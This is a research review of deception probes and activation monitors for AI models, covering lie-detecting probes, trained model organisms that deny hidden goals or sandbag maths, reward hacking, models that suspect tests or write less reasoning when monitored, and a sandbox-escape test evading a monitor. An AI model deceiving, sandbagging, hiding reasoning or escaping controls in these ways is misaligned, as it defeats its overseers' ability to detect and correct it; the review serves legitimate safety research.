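Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and the other used simple role-play. They tested the probes on more realistic cases where the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The probes' AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies.

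Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged this too weak for a robust defence. Apollo Research, which ran the study, could not easily explain a false alarm on a plainly honest reply. It also left open whether probes would work when the transcript doesn't reveal the deception.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving of AISI rebuilt the probe and could match the reported recall only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The published method averages the probe's scores over each reply and sets the threshold so that 1% of honest replies exceed it. The code instead pools the tokens from all the honest replies and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of those tokens exceed. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold on reply averages, recall on the role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

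A few short replies could cause a gap like this. Suppose 97 honest replies have 300 tokens each and low scores, while three others have 10 tokens each and high scores. The short replies contain 30 of the 29,130 tokens, or 0.1%, so they barely affect a threshold based on tokens. All three would exceed it, making the false-alarm rate 3% instead of 1%.

Cooney and colleagues report the corrected recall only for the role-playing dataset. The correction doesn't change the AUROC figures, but the study covered only one model, so it can't show a trend with scale.

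### Prompted lies in 31 models

To look for a trend, Cooney and colleagues took trivia questions that a model answered correctly when asked neutrally, then prompted it either to be honest or to lie. The test has about 5,000 answers, drawn from 64 prompts of each kind. They ran it on 31 open models with 2 billion to one trillion parameters and compared four detectors:

- The Apollo probe follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design and averages its score over the tokens of the answer.
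- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activation at the model's yes or no when someone asks whether its last message was a lie.
- The unrelated-questions classifier uses the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" on 50 questions that have nothing to do with the lie.
- The judge is another language model that reads the conversation, including any reasoning the model wrote before answering, but not the instruction to lie.

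Both probes read a single layer. Cooney and colleagues used separate data to choose the layer and the type of classifier for each model. One classifier option was a small neural network, so some of these probes may not be linear.

All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between balanced accuracy and capability ranging from 0.41 to 0.71. Capability is measured by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines benchmark results. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy is 0.89 on Qwen3.5 4B, which scores 27 on the index, and 0.74 on Qwen3 32B, an older and much larger model that scores 16.

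Within families, the effect of size is much less clear.

| Models, from smallest to largest | Apollo probe | Did-You-Lie probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 0.64, 0.74, 0.87, 0.74 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.80, 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, 27B, 35B, 122B | 0.89, 0.95, 0.88, 0.86 | 0.82, 0.93, 0.88, 0.92 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, E4B, 26B, 31B | 0.79, 0.83, 0.91, 0.95 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.77, 0.68 |

On Gemma 4, the Apollo probe improves with each increase in model size, while the Did-You-Lie probe does worst on the largest model. The two probes score 0.84 and 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters and the highest index score of all the models. The overall correlation therefore seems to be due in large part to differences between older and newer models. Some of the unevenness may also come from the thresholds, which Cooney and colleagues set for each model using ordinary chat replies.

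At least part of the judge's correlation with capability has a simpler explanation, which is that some of the models don't write out their reasoning. The judge scored between 0.52 and 0.60 on those models (Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models) and at least 0.74 on every other model.

### Models trained to lie

When a model is prompted to lie, the instruction is in its context, and a probe might detect the instruction instead of the lie. Cooney and colleagues therefore also tested 13 model organisms built on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Their hidden behaviors included assuming that the user is a woman, making up citations and underperforming on maths questions in English. Each organism denied its behavior when asked.

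A model trained to deny something may have learned only to produce the denial, without believing it is false. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence of such beliefs in most of them. Many of those organisms use Llama 3.3 70B, which seems to have little information about its own behavior. Even without training in any of four hidden behaviors, it claimed to have each one on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. The two Qwen base models did so on at most 2.5%.

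For their own organisms, Cooney and colleagues kept a denial only if the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also gave some organisms new tasks where the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. One task was to translate a user's sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The organisms with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of these tasks for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

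The filter on written reasoning gives the judge an advantage because it keeps only the lies that leave a visible clue in that reasoning. The judge's balanced accuracy of 0.82 is therefore probably higher than it would be on lies in general. The other detectors did not have this advantage, and they did much worse on trained lies than on prompted ones.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
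|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes rank trained lies equally well, so the difference in balanced accuracy between 0.52 and 0.65 probably comes from their thresholds. If the scores of lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 0.68 at the best threshold, but only 0.54 at a threshold with 1% false alarms. The Apollo probe's fall to near chance therefore exaggerates how much signal it lost, though the drop in AUROC from 0.91 to 0.75 is still large.

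The probes also seem to fail for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues repeated the gender test on an untrained Qwen 3.5 27B, with the belief and the denial written into its instructions. The Apollo probe's AUROC was only 0.68, so it detects this kind of lie poorly even when the model is just following a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.90 to 0.93, which suggests that its poor results on the trained organisms come from the training itself.

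Because all 13 organisms have 27 billion parameters, these results can't show whether trained lies become easier or harder to detect as models grow.

### Better results from more data and larger probes

In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 transcripts. Half contain a falsehood that the transcript itself exposes, such as a false claim about what a tool returned, so the labels hold for any model. They probed nine models: five Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 397 billion parameters, three of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 models with 30 to 550 billion, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion.

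They compared four kinds of probe, all reading the same six layers. The linear ensemble fits a linear probe to each layer at one token and averages the results. The MLP ensemble replaces each linear probe with a small neural network. The covariance probe combines the layers and uses the average activation over many tokens and how the activations vary together. The axial probe is a small transformer that reads all the layers over many tokens. On Kimi K3, the linear ensemble has 43,014 parameters and the axial probe has 8.1 million.

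Their main test of scale used agents that worked on a user's task while secretly pursuing another one. After each step, the researchers added a question about whether the model had done anything the user didn't ask for. They answered it once with "Yes" and once with "No", and took the difference between the probe's two scores. The probe had to rank steps taken once the secret task had begun above earlier steps and above steps by honest agents.

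All four probes did far worse on the smallest model in each family than on the largest, but in Qwen3.5 almost all of the improvement came by 27 billion parameters. At a 1% false-positive rate, the covariance probe caught 14% of the bad steps on the 2B Qwen3.5 model, 46% on the 9B, 75% on the 27B, 71% on the 122B and 73% on the 397B. In Nemotron-3, the linear ensemble caught 19%, 16% and 46% as model size increased.

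### The linear probe on the largest model

On Kimi K3, the linear ensemble's AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.94 for the MLP ensemble and 0.98 for both the covariance and axial probes. At a 1% false positive rate, the linear ensemble caught only 16% of the bad steps, while the axial probe caught 61% and the covariance probe 65%. The AUROC gap was wider on a second set of agent tasks, where the covariance and axial probes scored at least 0.97 with every wording of the question and the two ensembles scored between 0.73 and 0.85.

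We'd expect this pattern if very large models keep the relevant information but make it harder for a simple linear monitor to read, though several things count against that explanation. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, the linear ensemble caught more bad steps at 1% false positives than any other probe. The richer probes read many tokens, which may explain part of their lead on Kimi K3. The MLP ensemble reads the same single token as the linear one and closes about half of the gap in AUROC.

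The linear probes may also have been tuned too little. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the training settings on Qwen3.5 397B, and the linear probes' error was still falling at the highest learning rate they tried. On held-out transcripts like those used for training, the average linear probe did about equally well on Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 397B, with AUROCs of 0.923 and 0.925. The weakness on Kimi K3 therefore appeared only when the probes had to generalise to agents, and it is a result from a single model.

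### Models also got better at reporting on themselves

As a baseline that needs no probe or training data, Hollinsworth and colleagues used the model's own answer to the follow-up question. They took the log-probability of the reply that admits the falsehood and subtracted that of the reply that denies it.

In one test, models answered a multiple-choice question with a misleading hint and were then asked whether they would have given the same answer without it. The axial probe did better than self-report on the 2B Qwen3.5 model, but both scored close to the maximum from 9B up. Another test used politically sensitive questions that models developed in China sometimes answer falsely. All four probes scored between 0.61 and 0.80 on the 2B model and at least 0.98 on the larger ones. Self-report scored between 0.70 and 0.96 on the Qwen3.5 models and 1.00 on Kimi K3.

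Self-report improved too, which gives some support to the view that better probes mostly reflect better knowledge. A larger model may keep better track of whether its answer was false, and both its probabilities and its activations would then carry that information. Small models may also understand the follow-up question poorly. In the agent tests, rewording the question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the 2B model, but by at most 0.06 on models of 9B or larger.

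### Eight hidden goals

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms on Qwen 3.6 27B, and an eighth that they built themselves, which steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs. They asked each organism about its own goal and about goals it didn't have, so that some of its denials were lies and others were honest. They removed the written reasoning before running the probe on the text.

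| Organism | Linear ensemble, AUROC | Axial probe, AUROC | Self-report, AUROC | Axial probe, recall at 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Animal welfare | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Undue optimism | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Made-up citations | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| User is male | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
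| User is female | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Poor maths | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

The axial probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms. The linear ensemble did about as well, with a median of 0.90 compared with 0.91, so a larger probe added little. Self-report matched both. At a strict threshold, the axial probe missed most of the lies from six organisms and half of those from a seventh.

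The Bird Labs organism is an unusual control because it promotes the company only when its instructions identify the user as a business customer. For free users it behaves like the original model, so the same denial is presumably honest. The axial probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and only 2% of those to free users. But it still ranked the denials to free users above honest answers about other goals, with an AUROC of 0.75. If those denials are honest, part of the score depends on the subject of the question.

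The maths organism was the hardest to detect. When the conversation also included a maths question that the organism had answered badly, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as evidence that the organism may not believe it has the goal until something brings the goal up. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also did worst on this organism. However, the added turn shows the bad behavior, which makes the denial more like the falsehoods in the probe's training data. Any missed lie could be explained by saying the model lacked the belief, so this account needs evidence that doesn't depend on a detector.

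### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of metric. Cooney and colleagues emphasise balanced accuracy, while Hollinsworth and colleagues emphasise AUROC. In the hidden-goal tests, the axial probe had a median recall of 40% at 2% false positives, which is a balanced accuracy of about 0.69. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.65. The studies' results are nearly the same on this measure, even though Hollinsworth and colleagues had an easier task because they set each threshold on the organism's own honest answers.

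The axial probe still has a higher AUROC than the Did-You-Lie probe. For a closer comparison, Hollinsworth and colleagues left the written reasoning in place and dropped the follow-up question. Over the seven shared organisms, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. They then trained single-layer linear probes on their own data, which had medians between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. The type of probe therefore accounts for about half of the gap with the best layer and all of it with the worst.

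The other differences, including training data, account for at most about 0.11, and Hollinsworth and colleagues did not separate them. Cooney and colleagues trained the Did-You-Lie probe on answers about which country a city is in, which is far narrower than 28 families of transcripts. In the agent tests, the probes kept improving up to the full training set of about 153,000 transcripts. But more varied data doesn't always help. When Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe on the more varied material from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

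Filtering can't explain much of the gap, because both studies kept only lies whose written reasoning shows the hidden goal. But it limits how far either result applies to a model that conceals a goal without writing about it. The axial probe also seems to do better when the reasoning is left in the text. When the reasoning was removed and the follow-up question added, the probe's median over the seven organisms fell from 0.94 to 0.90, and its average on the two organisms with a belief about gender fell from 0.95 to 0.82.

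### A reversed trend in Gemma 3

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) at first seemed to find the opposite effect of scale. Kumar probed the Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters as they answered questions, having been told either to be honest or to lie. On plain text, AUROC was at least 0.998 at every size. Kumar then tested the probes on eight new styles, including pirate talk, slang and sarcasm, and reports an average AUROC across them of 0.759 for the 4B model and 0.485, or about chance, for the 27B.

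The cause was narrow training data. After Kumar added four of the styles to the training set, AUROC on the other four was 0.979 on the 4B model and 0.983 on the 27B. Both models evidently contained a signal that worked across styles, but training a probe only on plain text did not favor that signal over features that worked just as well on plain text. Larger models may have more such features, which would explain why the 27B probe failed so badly. Kumar tested this fix only on these two model sizes.

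Kumar also reports that the single direction along which the activations vary most gives an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while five directions give more than 0.90 at every model size. Deception has only a weak effect on that single direction. An ordinary linear probe also scores along one direction, but it forms that direction by combining several, and it was nearly perfect on the same data.

Although the model was told to lie, 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may be correct. Excluding these answers did not change the probes' AUROC, so the probes probably detect the instruction to lie more than the lie itself.

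### Transfer between kinds of deception

A deployed monitor would encounter kinds of deception its builders didn't anticipate. Kumar found that probes trained on one kind often failed on another, and retraining them at the layer best suited to the new kind didn't help. The AUROC gap was still 0.34 on the 12B model and 0.43 on the 27B, so this limited evidence suggests that transfer is no easier in larger models.

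Natarajan and colleagues studied a type of probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced. These probes train on the same factual sentences, placed after an instruction to be honest or an instruction to deceive. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 versions on Gemma 2 9B and found that the wording of the two instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the layer accounted for 2.7%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the wording accounted for 71.0%. The wording evidently mattered no less in the model that was nearly eight times larger, though the two models come from different families.

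With the standard instructions, the Gemma probe's AUROC averaged 0.689 over ten deception datasets. On one dataset, where the model lies under pressure about facts it knows, it scored only 0.374, meaning it usually ranked lies below honest answers. Instructions about lying under pressure raised that score to 0.697. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset would raise the overall average to 0.797, but Natarajan and colleagues made that choice after seeing the results. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. With labelled examples, a linear probe can therefore separate almost any one kind of deception from honest answers, although some of these scores may come from quirks of the dataset.

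*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* offers an explanation for poor transfer, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It reports that probes restricted to a small set of the activations' principal components did nearly as well on new datasets as probes trained there. An ordinary probe's most heavily weighted directions seemed to encode surface features of its training set. Finding the better components is harder without labels from the new dataset. When a language model picked them from examples of what each one responds to, the transfer gap closed by 78% on a test about insider trading but only 25% on one about deliberate underperformance.

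Poor transfer also produces false alarms. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to flag suspect answers while training models, with a threshold that caught 90% of lies. On Llama 70B, a probe trained on the same dataset flagged 0.3% of honest answers, and probes trained on two other datasets flagged 3.7% and 14%. On Qwen 32B, the same-dataset probe flagged 1.9% of honest answers, and the probes from other datasets flagged between 43% and 67%.

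In the same study's main result, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% for a 1B model and 14% for a 405B model. The researchers fixed the detector's recall at 99% at every size, so this difference shows that the training method worked better on larger models, not that the detector caught a larger share of lies.

### What would settle the question

Nobody has yet trained the same hidden goals into models of many sizes and compared how well a fixed kind of linear probe detects them. Qwen3.5 would be a good choice, since Hollinsworth and colleagues have already probed five sizes of it. At each size, researchers could train two model organisms to give the same denial, one truthfully and the other as a lie, so that a probe could not use the wording to tell them apart. Researchers would also have to confirm the hidden beliefs through behavior on new tasks, as Cooney and colleagues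 did with translation, and keep lies that the model's written reasoning does not reveal.

Researchers should train all the probes on the same dataset, covering many styles and kinds of deception, and choose layers and thresholds before seeing the test data. They also need to report both AUROC and recall at a 1% false positive rate on ordinary conversations.

Comparing the scores of a linear probe, self-report and a richer probe at each model size would help separate the explanations. If the linear probe improved while self-report stayed the same, that would suggest larger models store the relevant beliefs more accessibly. If both improved together, better self-knowledge would be the simpler explanation. If the richer probe increasingly outperformed the linear one on the same tokens, as the MLP ensemble did on Kimi K3, larger models would be getting harder for linear monitors to read even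 as they held more of the information.

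## Whether the trend reaches the most capable models in use

Researchers have probed open models as large as Kimi K3, where a linear probe caught far fewer of an agent's bad steps than richer probes did. Less is known about closed models because their developers rarely disclose parameter counts and usually publish tests of a monitor built for one model. Such tests can show whether probes are good enough for a commercial product, but not whether they improve with scale.

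### Google's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that flag users asking for help with cyberattacks. The task is hard because a request to break into a system can look much like a request to secure one. The probes read a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the results helped shape monitors that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini.

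The researchers' simplest probe scores every token with one set of linear weights and averages the scores. It missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. They made the long prompts by surrounding short requests with whole code repositories, and ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts.

Averaging explains most of this failure. Suppose each token of an attack scores 10, each token of ordinary code scores −1, and the threshold is 0. If a 100-token attack is followed by 400 tokens of code, the average score is 1.2, so the probe flags it. If the same attack sits inside 900,000 tokens of code, the average is almost −1, and the probe misses it.

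Taking the highest token score instead of the average avoids the dilution, but it makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
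|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The moving-average probe uses the same kind of linear weights as the averaging probe and differs only in how it combines the token scores. Its low miss rate suggests that a linear direction still picked out the attacks in long prompts, and that the averaging probe missed them because of how it combined the scores. But the moving-average probe also raised false alarms on 13.55% of long ordinary prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security.

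An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. Its weights must add up to 1 over the whole prompt, so hundreds of thousands of other tokens can dilute the signal from a short attack. The rolling version takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. Both versions first pass the activations through a small neural network, so neither is a linear monitor.

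Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well as changing its design, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the memory of Google's chips, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out.

The rolling probe also missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

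Combining the probe with a language model worked better. The probe classifies the clear cases, and uncertain ones go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When 8% of prompts went to Gemini, the combination had a lower error than either detector alone, although the error bars were wide. The error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

The main results all come from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they don't show how a probe's error changes with model size. They do show that a probe can work well on short prompts and be almost useless on long ones, a failure that the safety datasets in Wu and Wei's scaling study would not reveal.

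Anthropic also uses a probe in production, as part of Constitutional Classifiers++, a defence against jailbreaks that it described in January 2026. Kramár and colleagues cite that work as evidence that probes are a promising way to detect misuse with little compute. A working probe on a deployed model is good evidence that the method is practical, but it doesn't show how legibility changes with model size.

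### Rare events and false alarms

Google weights false alarms heavily because real attacks are rare. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are bad, and its monitor catches 95% of the bad ones at a 1% false positive rate. The monitor correctly flags 95 exchanges but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

The next table keeps the 95 correct flags and lowers the false positive rate.

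| False positive rate | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate has to fall by a factor of about 105 while recall stays the same. Raising the threshold isn't enough, because a higher threshold also misses more bad exchanges. If the scores of bad and harmless exchanges follow bell curves of equal width, the threshold at which half the flags are correct catches only 54 of the 100 bad exchanges.

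To keep catching 95, the probe has to improve. Under the same assumption, 95% recall at a 1% false positive rate corresponds to an AUROC of 0.9975. Keeping 95% recall with a false positive rate low enough for half the flags to be correct requires an AUROC of about 0.99993, so the probe's error (1 − AUROC) has to fall by a factor of about 35.

Wu and Wei's results suggest how much larger a model would have to be to reduce the error 35-fold. On general harm in the Qwen2.5 family, each doubling of model size multiplied the all-layer probe's error by 0.75. At that rate, the reduction would take about 12 doublings, or a model about 5,000 times as large. On truth, each doubling multiplied the error by 0.86, so the same reduction would take more than 23 doublings. These estimates extrapolate the scaling laws far beyond the models Wu and Wei tested, and real scores may have more extreme values than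 a bell curve allows. Still, waiting for larger models would be a slow way to solve the problem.

A second detector can help much sooner. In the example, the monitor flags 10,094 exchanges, about 1% of traffic, which is few enough that the operator can run a slower classifier on all of them. If that classifier confirms 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones, about 86 correct flags and 100 false ones remain. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but a harmless request to test a company's own network might confuse both.

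### Goodfire's monitors for reward hacking

The base rate matters much less when the bad behavior is common. Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score on a task without doing what its designers wanted, seems to be common in agents. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) found it in 50% to 96% of runs, across three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three standard tests for agents. If half of 1,000 runs involve hacking, a monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate raises 475 correct flags and five false ones.

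Goodfire's researchers computed a difference-of-means direction from simple code examples with and without cheating. They then searched internet text for the passages that scored highest along this direction. One passage described manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another described a model that cheated by hiding information in an image.

This is a useful check because neither passage resembles the code examples that defined the direction. The direction appears to track a general idea of cheating, so it might detect forms of cheating that nobody wrote examples of. But both passages only describe cheating, so a monitor that relied on this direction alone could flag an honest agent summarising an article about rigged speed tests.

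Goodfire also trained probes to detect the signal, and reports that they generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases missed by a language model reading the agent's written reasoning. That is encouraging for monitoring very capable open models, especially since Kimi K3 is the model on which the linear lie detectors did poorly. But the three models come from different developers, so comparing them would mix the effect of size with differences in training.

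The 50% to 96% figure also depends on a broad definition of hacking. Goodfire's examples include reasoning about hidden tests and recalling a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem independently. More serious misconduct is presumably much rarer, so the base-rate problem applies again. According to Goodfire, Anthropic's investigation of recent cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts. If nearly all of them were harmless, a 1% false positive rate would produce about 4.8 million false flags.

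### Longer runs and unwritten reasoning

More capable models also change what a monitor has to do. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes agents that work through long tasks with growing autonomy. Every extra step gives a monitor another chance to raise a false alarm. When false alarms are rare, a monitor needs roughly half the false positive rate per step to keep the same rate per run if the agent takes twice as many steps. In Wu and Wei's tests on Qwen2.5, doubling model size reduced the all-layer probe's error by at most about a quarter. If false alarms per step fell at a similar pace, doubling both model size and run length would still increase false alarms per run.

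Operators typically monitor an agent with another language model, which reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text the agent writes before acting. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked how well such monitoring is likely to work on new models. Many of the properties that this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

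One of these properties is how much a model needs to write to solve a problem. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing any working, while the limit for the models tested earlier was about six minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

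OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) connects unwritten reasoning more directly to scale. Base models that predict text better can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and some architecture changes also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of how easily people can monitor a model, but concludes that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

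Some agents can already act without alerting a monitor that reads only their actions. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex steps.

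These findings are the main argument for monitoring activations. Reasoning that a model doesn't write down still has to happen in its activations, so a probe might detect a plan that never appears in the text. Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more weight on monitoring misbehavior that models don't put into words. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative to a monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also wants to trace the causes of unwanted behavior, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

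Activation monitors don't become more accurate just because they are needed more. A linear probe can detect a plan the model hasn't written down only if the relevant concept has a direction at the layer being probed and researchers can find examples to train the probe on. Those examples may become harder to find as models write out less of their reasoning. For example, to label lies that models had been trained to tell, Cooney, Africa and Irving kept only denials where the model's written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. If future models leave that reasoning out, researchers will need other evidence of what a model believes.

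*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess the future of five sources of evidence about a model's behavior, including its internal activations, written reasoning and visible behavior. Activations could therefore become weaker evidence, and training can change what a probe detects.

### Models that suspect a test

Very capable models often suspect that someone is testing them. In AISI's pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that agents wrote much less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

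Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic looks for suspicion that affects behavior. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the interpretability readings connect the model's suspicion to a particular choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

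These figures don't show whether suspicion makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much, which is cheema's main complaint. They also compare successive models rather than different sizes within one family. Results from open models conflict on whether evaluation awareness is easier to read in larger models.

Researchers training a linear monitor usually have to stage examples of serious misconduct, because real cases are scarce, but they can take harmless examples from ordinary traffic. Suppose a model internally classifies 96% of the staged cases and 5% of the ordinary ones as tests. A probe that detected only this classification would catch 96% of the staged misconduct with a 5% false positive rate, but it would miss nearly all misconduct in cases the model classified as real use.

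This problem arises only when a model suspects it is being tested, so it probably gets worse as models get better at recognizing tests. Researchers can reduce it by including harmless tests among the negative examples, so that suspicion no longer predicts the label. They would also need staged misconduct realistic enough that the model doesn't suspect a test, which becomes harder to write as models improve.

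### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained natural language autoencoders to reveal things in a model that nobody had thought to look for. Each autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study, one that turns an activation into a written description and one that rebuilds the activation from that description alone. As with a sparse autoencoder, training reduces the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations. A description that leaves out important information leads to a poor reconstruction, so the first copy learns to write more informative ones.

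This training goal doesn't require the description to be readable or true, so the researchers start by training both copies on summaries of the text that produced each activation. After this step, the second copy accounts for about 30% to 40% of the variance in activations, and further training raises that to between 60% and 80%. A penalty during training keeps the descriptions from drifting into unreadable text.

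Researchers can use the descriptions to find surprising causes of a model's behavior. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user's first language as Russian, and the researchers used this clue to find faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. A linear monitor would have found this only if someone had already thought to train a probe for the user's supposed first language.

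In another experiment, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of the model's plan for a poem. They rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time. So the descriptions capture some information that the model uses, though not reliably enough to control its output.

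The descriptions also contain false details. A passage about a royal dynasty might lead to a description that names a king the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several neighbouring tokens. These errors are acceptable when a researcher is looking for ideas to check by other means, but they are a serious weakness in an automatic alarm.

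Like sparse autoencoders, decoders may miss rare concepts. If a concept accounts for 0.1% of the variance in activations, leaving it out of the description adds little to the reconstruction error.

A decoder also needs far more computation than a linear probe. A linear probe on an activation with 4,096 entries needs about 8,000 arithmetic operations. A decoder built from a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations for each token it writes, or about 1.4 trillion for a description of 100 tokens, so running one on every token of a long prompt is impractical.

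Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their decoders a complement to existing techniques, and that seems right for linear monitors. A decoder can help explain the cases that a probe flags when it screens all traffic. It can also suggest a concept to monitor, and researchers can then collect examples and train a probe for it. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that turn activations into text, but that these tools are not reliable enough to be its main defence.

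The researchers trained decoders on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and the decoders' descriptions became more informative during training on all three. Because the models differ in generation as well as size, this doesn't show whether larger models' activations are easier to put into words.

### The missing size curve

No developer has published how the performance of one linear monitor changes with model size across a family of frontier models. Some evidence of this kind exists for written reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* studied how the monitorability of chains of thought changes with pre-training model size and the amount of reasoning, and found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor.

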